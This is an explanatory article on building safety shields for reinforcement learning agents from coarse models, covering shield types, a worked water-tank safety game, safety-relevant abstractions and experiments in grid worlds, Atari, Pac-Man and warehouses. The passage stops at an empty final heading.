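# Building safety shields for reinforcement learning from partial knowledge and coarse models

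## What is a safety shield, and why does it need a model before learning begins?

A safety shield restricts a learning agent, at every step, to actions that still allow it to stay safe according to a model of its environment. Shields are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns a task by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives the next state and a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns a policy, a rule that assigns actions to states, and aims to collect as much reward as possible over time.

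The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action, together with a reward function. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a delivery drone on a grid, where the states are the cells and the actions are the four compass directions. Because of a southwest wind, a drone that chooses north moves one cell north with probability p and one cell northeast with probability 1 − p. If the northeastern cell contains a building, the drone crashes.

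The agent starts without these probabilities. It has to find out what its actions do by taking them.

### Why exploration breaks rules before the agent learns them

Reinforcement learning agents commonly explore by following the best policy found so far most of the time and, with some small probability ε, picking an action at random. This method does not distinguish harmless actions from disastrous ones. The problem is worst for model-free methods, which learn only from outcomes, without building a model of the environment. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note in their survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that such an agent has to explore many unsafe behaviours to learn that they are unsafe.

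An agent penalized for unsafe actions learns from the penalty only after it has acted unsafely, and it may never learn to avoid those actions completely. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. Without a shield, the agent reached a respectable average reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

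Older evidence from video games supports the same conclusion. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for Atari games and checked agents trained with four of the best methods then available and, for comparison, the older deep Q-network. All of the agents violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 properties held for every agent. Some of the violated properties look trivial to satisfy. In the game *Assault*, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, and every agent let it overheat even though not firing always prevents this.

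### What counts as a safety rule

Shields enforce safety rules. A rule is a safety rule if every run that breaks it has a finite opening stretch after which nothing can repair the violation. Logicians call that stretch a bad prefix. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety rule, because the crash completes a bad prefix. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not, because the drone might still arrive however long it has wandered.

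A safety rule can also concern timing. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, one of the papers that brought shields into reinforcement learning, give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, with one step per second, the rule reads:

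G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". So whenever the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must stay open for the two steps after that, which makes the sequence closed, open, closed a bad prefix.

An algorithm can translate such a formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the run step by step and, in this case, tracks how long the valve has been open. Combining the automaton with the model of the environment turns every safety rule into a set of unsafe combined states that the agent must never enter.

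### Two places to put the shield

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding, and later work often calls it pre-shielding. In post-posed shielding, or post-shielding, the agent chooses first and the shield replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

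The choice between pre-shielding and post-shielding is mostly practical. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several popular algorithms do, and it leaves the final decision to the learner. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, even with a finished policy that no longer learns. But if the agent proposes one action and the environment executes another, it is unclear which action should be credited with the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues considered either penalizing the rejected action or giving it the reward that followed the replacement. In both cases the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training ends.

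They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. In one of their grid worlds, which had a moving opponent to avoid, the only agent to find the optimal path was the one that ranked three actions and was not punished for corrected ones. This is one small experiment, but it suggests that how a shield corrects an agent can affect what the agent learns.

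### Absolute and probabilistic shields

An absolute shield permits an action only if the agent can avoid every unsafe state afterwards, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model. The calculation ignores the model's probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent in a game. The states from which the agent can always stay safe form the winning region, and the shield keeps the agent inside it. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver packages while a second drone flew nearby. In the shield's model, the second drone was trying to collide with the first. The shielded agent had no collisions during training and settled on a good policy in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed.

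This standard can be impossible to meet. If a sensor may fail at any moment, or a gust may push the drone anywhere, an opponent who controls the sensor or the wind always wins and no state is safe. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced an alternative for such cases. A probabilistic shield computes, for each action, the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of future steps, the lookahead h, on the assumption that the agent behaves as cautiously as possible from then on:

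risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′, h − 1), summed over the next states s′

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and m(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability, under any policy, of reaching an unsafe state from s′ in the remaining h − 1 steps. The shield permits the action if its risk is at or below a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer use a lookahead of 15 steps and a threshold of 0.05 in their introductory code example. If no action meets the threshold, their shield falls back on the least risky one.

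A probabilistic shield benefits from a limited lookahead because an event with a tiny but constant chance at every step will happen eventually if the agent runs forever. Without a time limit, the shield can therefore end up nearly as strict as an absolute one.

An agent can exceed the risk threshold even when the shield permits every action it takes, because the usual design keeps no record of risks already taken. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four steps, each offering a harmless action and one that leads to disaster with probability 0.1, under a specification that caps the total risk at 0.1. At each step the agent could take the risky action once and play safe afterwards, so the shield permits the risky action every time. An agent that takes it at all four steps ends in disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34 per cent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement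 Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a shield that carries a running budget of permitted risk. This makes the shield more complicated, because it must track the budget from state to state.

### Permissiveness

A shield that only lets the agent stand still may be perfectly safe, but it is useless. The more actions a shield allows, the more permissive it is. The ideal shield is maximally permissive, meaning it blocks an action only when, under the model, there would be no way to guarantee safety afterward.

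In another of the drone experiments by Könighofer and colleagues, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the drone learned to fly between the buildings, keeping slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone did. With a threshold of zero, it flew all the way around them, and its final reward was lower. With either of the two shields that tolerated some risk, the drone also learned faster and earned more reward than it did without a shield.

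Permissiveness depends on the model as well as the threshold. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, but only relative to the model. Every action the shield blocks would have a real chance of causing a violation in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far. The actual environment may be far less dangerous, so a vague model restricts the agent even when the shield uses it as well as possible.

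### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

A shield needs a model because it can act too late if it only checks whether the next state is one the rule marks as unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The car has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, when there is nothing abnormal yet for a monitor to detect.

Suppose the car covers 5 metres per step and braking reduces that by 1 metre per step in each step. If the driver brakes now, the car covers 4, then 3, then 2, then 1 more metres, 10 in all, so it cannot stop in time if the edge is 9 metres away. A one-step check still allows the driver either to brake or to hold the speed, because the car will be 5 or 4 metres short of the edge after the next step. Even if the driver brakes from the start, the check blocks nothing until two steps later, when the car is 2 metres from the edge and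 holding its speed of 3 metres per step would take it over. Braking then brings the car to the edge at 2 metres per step, and it goes over in the following step.

If the car had better brakes that reduced its speed by 2 metres per step, it would stop within 4 metres, and the same position at the same speed would be safe. The rule and the state are unchanged, so the difference between a safe action and a fatal one in this example comes from the dynamics, and the shield can only get that information from a model.

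How far ahead a shield must look varies widely. Giacobbe and Kroening call a property shallow if every violation could still have been avoided at most 10 frames before it happened, and looking 3 steps ahead was enough to fix the violations they considered simple. In *Bowling*, by contrast, when a ball misses every pin, the player released it hundreds of frames earlier. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) imagine a robot that looks only two steps ahead. It avoids a nearby vat of acid, then steps onto a conveyor belt that ends in another vat.

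Small delays matter too. Control engineers use safety filters, which are closely related to shields and take over when a system enters a computed danger zone. In experiments reported in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026), a filter with the basic danger zone kept 5 to 11 of 100 runs free of collisions. When the zone was expanded by one time step, 67 to 89 runs were free of collisions.

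### The main downside, and whether it is avoidable

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it requires an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that this is unavoidable because, when the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, there is no other way to know which actions are permitted.

The argument that a shield needs a model is convincing, but it leaves open where the model comes from and when. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object to letting the agent gather data first and then computing a shield from a model fitted to the data, because nothing protects the agent while it gathers the data, which is exactly the period a shield should cover. Goodall and Belardinelli learn the dynamics from the agent's own experience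 and ask people only to label which states are unsafe. On a small set of Atari games, this cut violations during training compared with other safety-aware methods, but they acknowledge that it loses the strict guarantees of classical shielding. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume data from earlier runs or from a simulator. Such data can supply the first model, but without them people have to write it if a violation during training is unacceptable.

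A rough model may be enough. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, planning ahead requires only a coarse abstraction, a smaller model that groups many real states together. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real environment can show. Writing such a model still takes work, and Pranger and Könighofer, whose software automates most of the other steps, describe building a faithful model as the remaining barrier.

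What people know in advance takes several forms:

- **A safety-relevant fragment.** The model keeps only the features that can affect the rule. For the drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and the delivery address.
- **A transition graph.** The designer knows which next states are possible after each action but not how likely they are, which is the starting point of Brorholt and colleagues.
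- **Ranges of probabilities.** The designer can bound each probability from below and above, which gives an interval MDP, or can write the probabilities as formulas over a few unknown parameters.
- **Physical limits.** In the driving experiment of Alshiekh and colleagues the car moves 3 pixels per step and turns by at most 7.5 degrees. Limits like these bound where it can be one step later, even if nobody can say what the learning agent will do.

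One model can combine several of these. In Alshiekh and colleagues' worked example, the model of a water tank includes known limits on inflow and outflow but omits the heater's energy consumption, which the agent is meant to learn.

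## How is a shield computed from a coarse model?

An absolute shield treats the environment as an opponent in a game. An algorithm computes the shield by building this game from the safety rule and the coarse model, then solving it. Alshiekh and colleagues worked out this construction for reinforcement learning, and their example of a hot water tank is small enough to solve by hand.

The tank holds up to 100 litres, and the agent controls its inlet valve. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open and none if it is closed, and 0 to 1 litres flow out in either case. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litres per second while it is closed. The safety rule requires that the tank never overflow or run dry, and that the valve keep each new setting for at least three seconds, because frequent switching wears it out.

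The agent's task is to save energy by learning how the heater's consumption depends on the level. The model leaves this energy curve out. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the amount of computation a shield needs depends only on the rule and the coarse model, so a more complicated heater would not make the shield harder to compute.

### From real states to labels

A real tank has infinitely many states, since the level can be any number between 0 and 100. The construction first reduces these states to a finite set of labels. An observer function f assigns each real state s a label f(s), and the shield receives only the label. For the tank, the label is the one-litre band that contains the level: 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on up to 99 to 100.

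These coarse labels slightly restrict the agent. A tank with half a litre left is not dry, but it has the same label as one about to run dry. The model therefore treats the whole bottom band as dry and the whole top band as overflowing, so the agent has to keep the level between 1 and 99 litres.

### The condition a coarse model must meet

The model itself is an automaton that reads a run as a sequence of pairs, each made up of an action and a label. After each pair it moves to a new state, and if the model rules out what has just happened, it moves to a rejecting state. The automaton is an abstraction of the real MDP if it meets the following condition:

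*For every run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, … that the real environment can produce, the automaton reads the corresponding labels and actions without ever rejecting.*

This is the precise requirement for an abstraction to be conservative. The automaton may also accept behaviors that never happen. It can have finitely many states even if the real environment has infinitely many, and a designer can write it without knowing the environment exactly.

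The tank's automaton has 100 states, one for each band. Suppose the level is in band k, between k and k + 1 litres. After a second with the valve open, it has risen by at most 2 litres, so it lies in band k, k + 1 or k + 2. After a second with the valve closed, it has fallen by at most 1 litre, so it lies in band k or k − 1. The automaton accepts exactly these moves. It contains no probabilities, and it covers every tank that respects the flow limits, whether the outflow is steady, random or scheduled.

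The condition is easy to break by accident. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a set of lecture slides by Alechina and Logan, retells the example with a level that rises by 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. These figures leave out the outflow. If 1 litre flows in and 1 litre flows out, the level stays the same. An automaton built from the slides' figures would reject that run, so it would not be an abstraction of the original tank.

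### Combining the model with the rule

A second automaton represents the rule. To enforce the three-second condition, it uses six states to track how long the valve has been open or closed: closed for one second, closed for two, closed for three or more, and the same three for open. Switching the valve breaks the rule except in the two "three or more" states. A level below 1 or above 99 breaks the rule in any state.

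The two automata run side by side, so each combined state pairs a level band with a valve history. The 100 bands and 6 histories give 600 combinations. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all violations of the rule into a single error state and add another state for runs that the model rules out, which count as wins for the agent. This brings the total to 602 states.

The rule's memory can make the combined system much larger. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) study rules that limit a vehicle's speed, acceleration or the rate at which its acceleration changes. The shield cannot compute any of these from a single position, so it has to store a history of positions. They prove that a history of k states is enough for a rule about the k-th derivative of position (speed is the first, acceleration the second), and that in general no shorter history is enough.

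### The game

The 602 states are the positions in a safety game, which the agent wins by never entering the error state. In each round, the agent chooses a valve setting, and the environment then chooses the next level from the bands the model permits.

The order of moves matters because an agent that already knew the next level could choose more freely. Alshiekh and colleagues let the environment move first in their formal definition, but in their tank example the agent chooses its action before the level changes. Cano and colleagues define the game with the agent moving first, as do Alechina and Logan. This order is right for a tank because the agent sets the valve without knowing the next second's outflow.

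### Working backwards to the winning region

The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can always stay safe. To find it, the algorithm starts from the error state and works backwards, collecting the states outside the region, which Könighofer and colleagues call dangerous. In each round, it adds every state where, whichever action the agent takes, some choice by the environment leads to a state already collected. The algorithm stops when a round adds nothing, and the remaining states are the winning region.

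Alechina and Logan illustrate the procedure with a game of three states, 0, 1 and 2, in which only state 2 is unsafe. The agent can choose "stay" or "go". In state 1, the environment can respond to either choice by moving to state 2, so the first round adds state 1. In state 0, the agent can choose "stay" and remain there, so the second round adds nothing. The winning region is state 0 alone, and the only safe action there is "stay", because "go" might lead to state 1.

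In the water tank, the algorithm needs two rounds to find all the dangerous states:

1. **Round 1.** Suppose the valve has been closed for one or two seconds and the level is between 1 and 2. Opening the valve now breaks the three-second rule, and leaving it closed may take the level below 1. Both actions can lose, so the state is dangerous. The same is true if the valve has been open for one or two seconds and the level is between 97 and 99, since closing breaks the rule and another second of inflow may take the level above 99. This round adds six states.
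2. **Round 2.** Suppose the valve has been closed for one second and the level is between 2 and 3. The valve has to stay closed, and a second later the level may be between 1 and 2, which is a state from round 1. At the other end, a valve that has been open for one second at a level between 95 and 97 has to stay open, and the level may reach 97 to 99. This round adds three states.
3. **Round 3.** Suppose the valve has been open for three seconds or more and the level is between 3 and 4. Closing it could lead to a state from round 2, but leaving it open is harmless. The agent has a safe action, so the state remains in the winning region and the shield will only have to block closing. The other states near the limits have a safe action too. This round adds nothing, and the algorithm stops.

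Nine combinations of level and valve history are therefore losing states, even though the level is still between 1 and 99 and nothing has yet gone wrong. This agrees with Alshiekh and colleagues, who report that most states of the game are winning and a few are not.

### Reading off the allowed actions

The shield allows an action if every outcome that the model permits lies in the winning region. For the tank, the whole shield fits into a small table:

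| Valve history | Levels in the winning region | The valve may be open next | The valve may be closed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 1 to 99 | below level 93 | from level 2 |
| Open for 1 second | 1 to 95 | always | never |
| Open for 2 seconds | 1 to 97 | always | never |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 1 to 99 | below level 97 | from level 4 |
| Closed for 1 second | 3 to 99 | never | always |
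| Closed for 2 seconds | 2 to 99 | never | always |

Two of these numbers are the limits that Alshiekh and colleagues give for switching the valve. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, during which the level may rise by 2 litres per second, so the agent can open it only when the level is at most 99 − 3 × 2 = 93. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which the level may fall by 1 litre per second, so the agent can close it only when the level is at least 1 + 3 × 1 = 4.

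If the valve could switch at any time, the same calculation would let the agent open it at any level up to 97 and close it at any level from 2 upward. The calculation derives the stricter limits from the switching rule and the flow limits together, so nobody has to work them out beforehand. If the flow limits were looser, the limits on opening and closing the valve would be stricter still.

All of this computation happens before learning begins. After that, the shield only has to track the level band and the valve history and look up the matching row.

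### The cost of the computation

Solving the game is the fast part. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis on shields and related methods, cites the classical result that solving time grows only in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second on an ordinary desktop computer.

A shield becomes harder to compute as the number of states grows. According to Alechina and Logan, the number of states in a rule's automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula, on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) for a formula of length n. The tank's rule needs only six states, but that number is multiplied by the number of states in the model. Könighofer and colleagues write that current methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

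One remedy is to solve the game in stages. For a vehicle with limits on both speed and acceleration, Cano and colleagues first solve the game with only the speed limit. They then discard the lost states and add the acceleration limit for the rest. In their experiments, this required substantially less computation than solving for both limits at once on the full set of histories.

### What the proofs guarantee

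Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of the shield. The first is correctness, which means that in every environment that the automaton abstracts, every run of the shielded agent obeys the rule and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. This holds for any learning algorithm, however badly it learns.

The proof assumes that the run starts in the winning region. Every state in this region has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in the region, and the shield allows only such actions. The run therefore never leaves the region, which does not contain the error state. A violation can occur only after the environment does something that the model rules out, in which case the automaton was not an abstraction of the environment. If the run starts outside the region, no shield can give the guarantee, and Könighofer and colleagues recommend relaxing the safety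 requirements if possible.

The other property is least interference, which means that the shield blocks the fewest actions of all the shields that enforce the rule in every environment the abstraction covers. To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues take any action that the shield blocks and construct an environment in which every other shield would have to block it too. At each step, this environment picks uniformly at random among the outcomes that the abstraction permits, so every finite sequence of events that the abstraction permits has some chance of happening. Since the shield blocked the action, the environment player in the game can force a violation after it, and because the rule is a safety rule, the violation comes after finitely many steps. The random environment may happen to make the same moves, so an agent that took the action would have some chance of violating the rule, whatever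 it did afterwards.

A shield with this property is maximally permissive. *Towards Responsible AI* notes that a safety game has at most one maximally permissive strategy, which depends only on the current state. A simple table is therefore enough for the tank.

### Why least interference depends on the model

The environment constructed in the proof has to be consistent with the model, but it does not have to resemble the real environment. Suppose the outflow of the real tank never exceeds 0.2 litres per second. If the level is 3.5 and the agent closes the valve for three seconds, the level falls to 2.9 at worst, which is safe. The shield still blocks the action because the model also allows for tanks that lose a litre per second, and in one of those the level could fall to 0.5.

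A designer who knew the true limit could write it into the model and get a more permissive shield. The proof of least interference would hold for both shields, so it cannot show whether a model is needlessly vague.

Watching the tank does not help either, as long as the model stays the same. Even after hours of outflow below 0.2 litres per second, the automaton still permits an outflow of 1 litre in the next second, because it tracks the current level but does not use past flows to narrow the range of possible outflows.

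Probabilistic shields have similar guarantees. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute their shield on a finite abstraction and use it in the full environment, which may be much larger. They prove that the shield is sound there and that an agent that has complied so far can always continue to comply, even under the worst probabilities the model permits. These guarantees also depend on the abstraction.

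### What the shield does to learning

A shield changes the problem the agent is learning to solve, but a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs still converges with a shield in place. Alshiekh and colleagues show this by treating the environment and the shield together as a new MDP, whose states include the state of the shield.

The argument holds only if the agent sees the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the tank, the shield sometimes lets the agent close the valve at level 50 and sometimes does not, depending on how long the valve has been open. An agent that sees only the level cannot tell why the shield's response varies. With simpler rules that only forbid certain states, the agent often does not need this extra information. The argument also assumes, as Könighofer and colleagues note, that the shield stays the same over time, so it does not cover a shield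 that changes as data come in.

### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested the construction in four simulated domains, which differed in how closely the shield's model matched the environment. They used exact models for two grid worlds, in which a robot had to avoid walls and, in one of them, a moving opponent. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster.

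The tank's model was rough in the way described above. The researchers generated a specific tank whose energy curve had several local minima. Agents with and without a shield both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time. Because the researchers generated the tank themselves, they could be sure that it respected the flow limits. The experiment therefore shows that a rough model can be good enough when its limits are true, but not how hard it is to find true limits for a real tank.

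In the driving domain, the shield's input was even coarser and mainly recorded which sides of the car were near a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

The remaining domain was the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine collects divers. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it was not allowed to surface without divers while it had enough oxygen. The shield enforced these two rules using only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers, which it received directly from the simulator, while the agent learned from images of the screen. The shield prevented all violations and did not change the agent's score. In the version published in 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues replaced *Seaquest* with a small maze modelled on *Pac-Man*, which the shielded agent cleared from the first attempt onwards.

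## Which parts of the environment must the model contain?

The model of the water tank leaves out the heater because the heater's energy use doesn't affect the water level. In larger environments it is harder to tell what affects safety, since a feature that seems irrelevant now may matter several steps later. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) states a condition that a reduced model must meet and gives a method for finding the features it must keep.

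This method uses a constrained MDP, in which every action has a cost as well as a reward. A policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode (one attempt at the task) stays within a bound. If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost, the expected total cost equals the probability of a crash. The method restricts the agent's policy as a whole rather than each action, so it is not strictly a shield, but it needs the same safety-relevant fragment as a shield does.

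### When two states can share an abstract state

Let φ(s) be the abstract state that contains the real state s. Two real states s₁ and s₂ can share an abstract state only if both of these requirements hold for every action a:

1. The action costs the same in both states: C(s₁, a) = C(s₂, a).
2. Both states lead to each abstract state x with the same total probability: Σ P(s₁, a, s′) = Σ P(s₂, a, s′), summed over the next states s′ with φ(s′) = x.

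Rewards do not appear in either requirement, so two states can share an abstract state however much they differ in reward.

The requirement on next states is needed because states with equal costs can differ in what can happen next. A cell at the edge of a cliff and a cell in the middle of a field both have zero cost, but one more step from the edge may be fatal. The requirement prevents the two cells from sharing an abstract state. It still lets s₁ and s₂ lead to different real states, as long as those states also share an abstract state.

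This condition requires merged states to behave alike in every respect that affects cost. It is stricter than the condition for a conservative abstraction, which allows levels in the same one-litre band of the tank to behave differently. Under the stricter condition, a policy that depends only on the abstract state has exactly the same expected cost in the reduced model as in the real environment.

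### Tracing influences backwards

Nobody can check this condition pair by pair in an environment with millions of states. Many models, however, describe a state by a handful of variables, such as a position and a fuel level, and the designer can note which variables influence the next value of each one. The recipe then has three steps:

1. Start with the variables that appear in the cost.
2. Add every variable that influences one of these under any action.
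3. Repeat the second step until nothing new appears.

Simão and colleagues prove that a model with only these variables meets the condition. The repetition matters because an influence on safety can pass through several other variables before it affects the cost.

Simão and colleagues give the example of a taxi that must not run out of fuel, for which the passenger's position is irrelevant. Suppose the taxi can refuel only at one station. The cost function depends on the fuel level, which in turn depends on the taxi's position. That position depends only on where the taxi was before, so the recipe stops there. On a map with 25 cells, 20 fuel levels and 5 possible passenger positions, leaving out the passenger's position reduces the model from 2,500 states to 500.

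Now suppose that the taxi uses more fuel with a passenger on board. The fuel level then depends on whether there is a passenger, which depends on where the passenger was waiting. The model must therefore include that location, which had seemed irrelevant.

Simão and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe does not always find the smallest possible model. If every variable influences the cost, it removes none of them.

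### Six states that shrink to three

Their running example has two variables: a stage x, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and a feature y, which can be 0 or 1. At stage 0, both actions lead to stage 1 and chance determines y. From the start, y becomes 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p. At stage 1, the agent chooses action a or action b and moves on to stage 2:

| At stage 1 | Action a | Action b |
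|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | cost 1, reward 1 | cost 0, reward 0 |
| y = 1 | cost 1, reward 0 | cost 0, reward 1 |

The cost depends on the stage and the action but not on y, and y does not affect the next stage. The recipe therefore keeps only x, which reduces the six states to three. The condition holds at both stages. At stage 1, action a has cost 1 and action b has cost 0 whatever y is. At stage 0, both actions lead to stage 1 with total probability p + (1 − p) = 1. Since p cancels, the designer can write an exact safety model without knowing it.

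Suppose that p is 0.9 and the bound on expected cost is 0.1. A policy that observes only the stage can choose action a with probability at most 0.1, so its expected reward is at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that also observes y never needs to choose a when y is 1, where a earns nothing. It can use the whole cost allowance when y is 0, choosing a with probability 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The expected cost is still 0.1, but the expected reward rises to 0.20, the most any safe policy can achieve.

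### One overlooked influence

In a variant of this example, the only change is that action b has a cost of 0.5 instead of 0 when y is 1. The designer doesn't know this and leaves y out as before, so the reduced model still gives b a cost of 0.

The policy that sees only the stage has an expected cost of 0.1 in the model, but its real expected cost is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.145. The policy that was optimal before does worse because the reward leads it to choose b, the action whose cost the model omits, whenever y is 1. Its real expected cost is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is 50% above the bound.

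The two states at stage 1 no longer meet the first requirement, since b costs 0 in one and 0.5 in the other. A correct model would have to include y, and with it the probability p.

### Learning in the full environment, testing safety in the small one

The AlwaysSafe algorithm needs the abstract model in advance but learns the rewards and the full dynamics from data. Before an episode, it solves an optimization problem whose unknowns are the probabilities that the agent will be in each real state and take each action at each step, along with the same probabilities for the abstract states. Each abstract state's probability for an action must equal the sum of the probabilities for that action over the real states it contains. The algorithm maximizes reward over the real states, using optimistic estimates from the data, and applies the cost bound to the abstract states, using the designer's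 model.

The solution yields two policies. The abstract policy chooses actions using only the abstract state. It is safe from the first episode because its expected cost does not depend on anything the agent still has to learn, but its reward may be too low, as with the policy above that had a reward of 0.18.

The ground policy uses the full state and can eventually earn the maximum reward, but it can be unsafe while data are scarce. In the six-state example, suppose the true value of p is 0.9 but the data so far are consistent with any value from 0.6 upwards. The optimistic calculation uses p = 0.6, because that value gives the highest predicted reward, and lets the agent choose action a with probability 0.1/0.6 when y is 0. The true expected cost is then 0.9 × 0.1/0.6 = 0.15.

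AlwaysSafe therefore tests the ground policy before using it. It computes the policy's highest expected cost in any environment consistent with the data, and falls back on the abstract policy if that cost exceeds the bound. However, an optimal policy's expected cost often equals the bound, so even slight uncertainty can make it fail the test indefinitely. Another version of the algorithm avoids this by planning with a tighter bound, which it keeps tightening until the resulting ground policy passes the test against the original bound. If no policy can meet the tighter bound, this version also uses the abstract policy. Simão and colleagues prove that with high probability neither version ever exceeds the original bound during learning.

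They tested the algorithm in three environments, with 100 runs in each, against OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm that learns costs and dynamics from data alone:

- **A chain of three states.** The cost depends only on the action, so all three states merge into one. The agent had six steps and a cost bound of 3. OptCMDP exceeded the bound. All versions of AlwaysSafe respected it, but only the one that tightens the bound reached the optimal reward.
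- **The six-state example, with p = 0.9 and a bound of 0.1.** Without the test, the ground policy exceeded the bound. With the test, the algorithm never switched away from the abstract policy. When the researchers fixed the planning bound at 90 per cent of the real one, it switched after about 500 episodes but still fell short of the optimum. The version that adjusts the bound itself reached the optimum safely.
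- **A 4 × 6 grid with a cliff.** The cost depends on both coordinates, so no states merge. OptCMDP exceeded the bound for hundreds of episodes. AlwaysSafe never did, and it also lost less reward while learning, because avoiding the cliff helps the agent reach its goal.

These results support the method only at a very small scale, as the largest environment has 24 cells. Simão and colleagues also used narrower confidence intervals than their theory prescribes, so the experiments do not test the proven guarantee directly.

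The test cannot detect an overlooked influence. It searches all the dynamics that the data allow, but it takes the costs from the designer's model. In the altered example, where b has a hidden cost of 0.5, the unsafe policy would pass the test.

### Pac-Man and warehouse robots

Separating safety from reward in this way also makes much larger environments manageable. Jansen and colleagues applied their probabilistic shields to the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which a player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A complete model has to record which dots remain, and each dot doubles the number of states. But whether a ghost catches the player depends only on their positions and whose turn it is, so the shield's model can leave out the dots. For one maze, this reduced the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹².

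The ghosts and their behaviour must stay in the model. Jansen and colleagues learned this behaviour by watching ghosts in small mazes and counting how often they took each turn. To reduce the number of observations needed, they recorded the player's position only roughly, for example as near or far and north or south of the ghost. This second abstraction rests on the assumption that a ghost behaves the same way wherever the player is within such a zone.

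Even 10¹² states are too many to analyse at once. The researchers looked only ten steps ahead, computed the shield separately for each decision, and ignored ghosts too far away to reach the player in that time. This reduced each calculation to about a million states. The calculations for the largest maze still took five and a half hours on a single processor.

The shield built by Jansen and colleagues compares each action with the safest one available. It permits action a if δ · risk(a) is no greater than the lowest risk in that state. An action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one when δ = 0.5, and only the safest actions remain when δ = 1. The shield therefore always leaves at least one action. But if some action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any, for any positive δ. Jansen and colleagues temporarily lowered δ whenever the agent stopped making progress.

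Over 300 training games, the shield improved the average score in every maze:

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

Jansen and colleagues attribute the low win rates with three and four ghosts to the shield's lookahead of only ten steps, which is too short to keep the player from being surrounded. Another simplification may also have contributed. Although the model contained every relevant ghost, they saved time by computing the risk from each one separately and combining the results as if the risks were independent. In a corridor with a ghost at each end, the player can escape either ghost alone by walking away from it, so both separate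 risks may be zero even though the two ghosts together trap the player.

Their other study concerned forklift robots that collect packages from shelves and take them to an exit. The packages affect only the reward, so the safety model leaves them out and keeps the positions of the robots. Most of the danger is near the crowded exit, and the researchers shielded only the crossings closest to it:

| Shielded crossings | Average score | Successful episodes |
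|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding further crossings made little difference. A designer who knows where accidents happen can therefore leave out places as well as features.

### Building the fragment while the agent runs

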